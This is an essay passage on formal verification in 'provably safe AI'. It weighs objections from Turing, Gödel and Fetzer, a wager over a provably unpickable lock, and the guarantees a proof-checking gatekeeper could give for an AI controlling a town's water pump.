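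Some sceptics of formal verification cite a theorem that seems to rule it out. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Henry Rice later extended the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. So no tool can decide for every program whether it is safe.

If a controller opens a valve only when it finds an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, proving that the valve stays shut means proving Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unproven since 1742. Nobody needs such a controller, though. Omohundro's reply to the objection is that engineers don't have to verify every possible program, because they can design particular programs so that proofs exist. The tank's controller, for example, has a proof of a few lines.

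A gatekeeper avoids the problem in the same way. It only checks the proof that comes with a plan, and rejects the plan if the proof is missing or invalid, so it never has to decide whether the plan itself is safe. It will reject some safe plans, but within the model it will never accept an unsafe one. The theorem doesn't apply to a single run of an ordinary neural network, because the run always takes a fixed number of steps, but the time a proof takes is an obstacle there.

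Tegmark and Omohundro use a different theorem, Gödel's completeness theorem, to argue that proof is both possible and necessary. The theorem implies that any statement that holds in every situation satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a system cannot be proved safe, there must be a way to make it unsafe, and that a powerful enough AI system may well find it.

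This argument is incomplete because the theorem guarantees a violation only in some situation that the axioms permit, which may not be the actual one. In the tank example, without the rule about the sensor's accuracy, nobody can prove that the level stays below 95, because the remaining rules allow a faulty sensor. But a tank with a good sensor still won't overflow. The argument is stronger if an attacker can cause the violation, for instance by tampering with the sensor. It is a good reason to look for proofs where attackers are likely, but not evidence that every unproved system has an exploitable flaw.

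### Fetzer's argument

A more basic objection predates Guaranteed Safe AI by decades. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in Communications of the ACM that program verification was impossible in principle. Paulson (2025) summarises his reasoning in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. A running program is stored in the memory of a physical computer, so it is not a mathematical object. Proof gives knowledge of mathematical objects, while knowledge of physical ones comes from observation. Fetzer concluded that anyone who claims to have proved how a running program will behave has confused these two kinds of knowledge, which he called a "category error".

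Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, disputes the conclusion. He accepts that every proof rests on assumptions, for example that nobody can break the encryption a system uses. He thinks each assumption needs attention, but not necessarily from formal verification. The blogger egdaylight defends a narrower version of Fetzer's point, that people can prove properties of a mathematical model of a program but not of the program itself.

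The narrower version is correct, and verification engineers who publish their assumptions already accept it. Theorems about a model still hold, and there can still be evidence that the model fits the machine. For example, random testing found no bugs in CompCert's verified stages. That result about real computers could not have been deduced from the proof alone, but we would expect it if the proof's assumptions were nearly always true.

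By Fetzer's standard, nobody can prove that a bridge will stand either. According to figures cited by Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theoretical understanding later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Engineers achieved this with models, safety margins and inspections, without needing to be certain how the steel would behave.

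Dickson raises a practical version of Fetzer's problem. Even if a proof shows that a design is safe, a buyer has to know that the actual machine was built to that design, with no hidden changes or manufacturing faults. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie each proof to a specific system, but accepts that the buyer must still trust the hardware.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant the next time scientists revised their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the best current theories seem completely accurate in some domains, and that effects such as quantum gravity don't matter for present-day AI. That seems right for a water tank, which is much more threatened by a loose pipe than by a revision of quantum theory. Dalrymple and colleagues also concede that a perfect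 theory of physics wouldn't be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws.

### A bet on a lock

In 2024 the two sides found a way to test their disagreement. In *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro listed projects that could advance the approach, including a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. Hatfield-Dodds called this a "beautifully compact crux" and offered to bet that nobody would manage it. Omohundro declined, but another co-author of the 2024 paper staked $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

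The terms are fairly strict:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a formally verified design that rules out mechanical picking, or if fewer than three consistent copies of the lock exist.
- The design must allow at least 1,000 different keys, and people who try to pick the lock must be able to study it beforehand.
- If such a lock exists, his opponent wins at the end of 2027 provided that experts have made credible attempts to pick it and failed. A successful attempt wins the bet for Hatfield-Dodds.
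- If the outcome is unclear or nobody makes a credible attempt, each side gives half its stake to charity.

A lock is a good test because it is small and mechanical, and people try to defeat it. Even something this simple can be hard to specify. One commenter asked whether an electronic device shaped like a key, with cuts that adjust themselves, would count as a pick. Omohundro wanted designs that would resist even this. In an ordinary lock, the same parts read the key and check it, which lets a lockpicker feel for the right positions. Omohundro would separate these two functions, so that a lockpicker could learn nothing about the correct key from the part within reach.

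Someone who risks $1,000 to win $10,000 breaks even with a one in eleven chance of winning, or about 9%. Hatfield-Dodds's opponent later put the chance of winning below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months, but did not concede. As of July 2026, the discussion contained no report of a verified lock or a settlement, and the first deadline is the end of December. If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried, the result will be a fair criticism of how little attention the field gives to physical demonstrations, but weak evidence that such a lock is impossible.

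Larger demonstrations have also been difficult to arrange. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) set the goal of demonstrating a gatekeeper that improves both performance and robustness in at least one narrow domain, but the agency later concentrated its demonstrations on cybersecurity. In a talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported rapid progress with software. He said the success rate on one verification task had risen from 68% to 96% in a year and that his group was helping to verify the messaging service Signal.

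The proofs about power grid networks in the 2026 verification competition cover some physical behavior, but only in a simplified version of the physics. To turn them into a guarantee about a real grid, engineers would need measured limits on how far the grid departs from that simplified version.

### From the gatekeeper to the town

The water company could make several promises about its AI system, and a proof would support some of them much better than others.

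One possible guarantee is that no plan will reach the pump without a valid proof. This guarantee is about software, so nearly all of it still holds outside the computer. The engineers must make sure that the gatekeeper's hardware works, that nobody can tamper with it and that no other route leads to the pump. A permission system for an AI agent's payments and a DNA machine that follows a list offer similar guarantees.

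A guarantee that the tank won't overflow also depends on facts about the sensor, the pump and the rain. The engineers can measure each of these, leave a margin and decide when to check again. The guarantee is conditional and no more reliable than its least reliable assumption. If the sensor's error has a 1% chance of exceeding 10 units this year, a flawless proof can't reduce that chance, but the company can use the proof to see that it should inspect the sensor next. Engineers can give the same kind of guarantee for aircraft separation and power grid limits, provided that somebody keeps the measurements up to date.

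The company can't prove that the AI system's pumping will never harm anyone in the town. It could add particular harms to the specification, such as water pressure too low for the fire brigade, and prove that the plans avoid each one. But it can't prove that the list is complete, because nobody has a model of everything the town does with its water.
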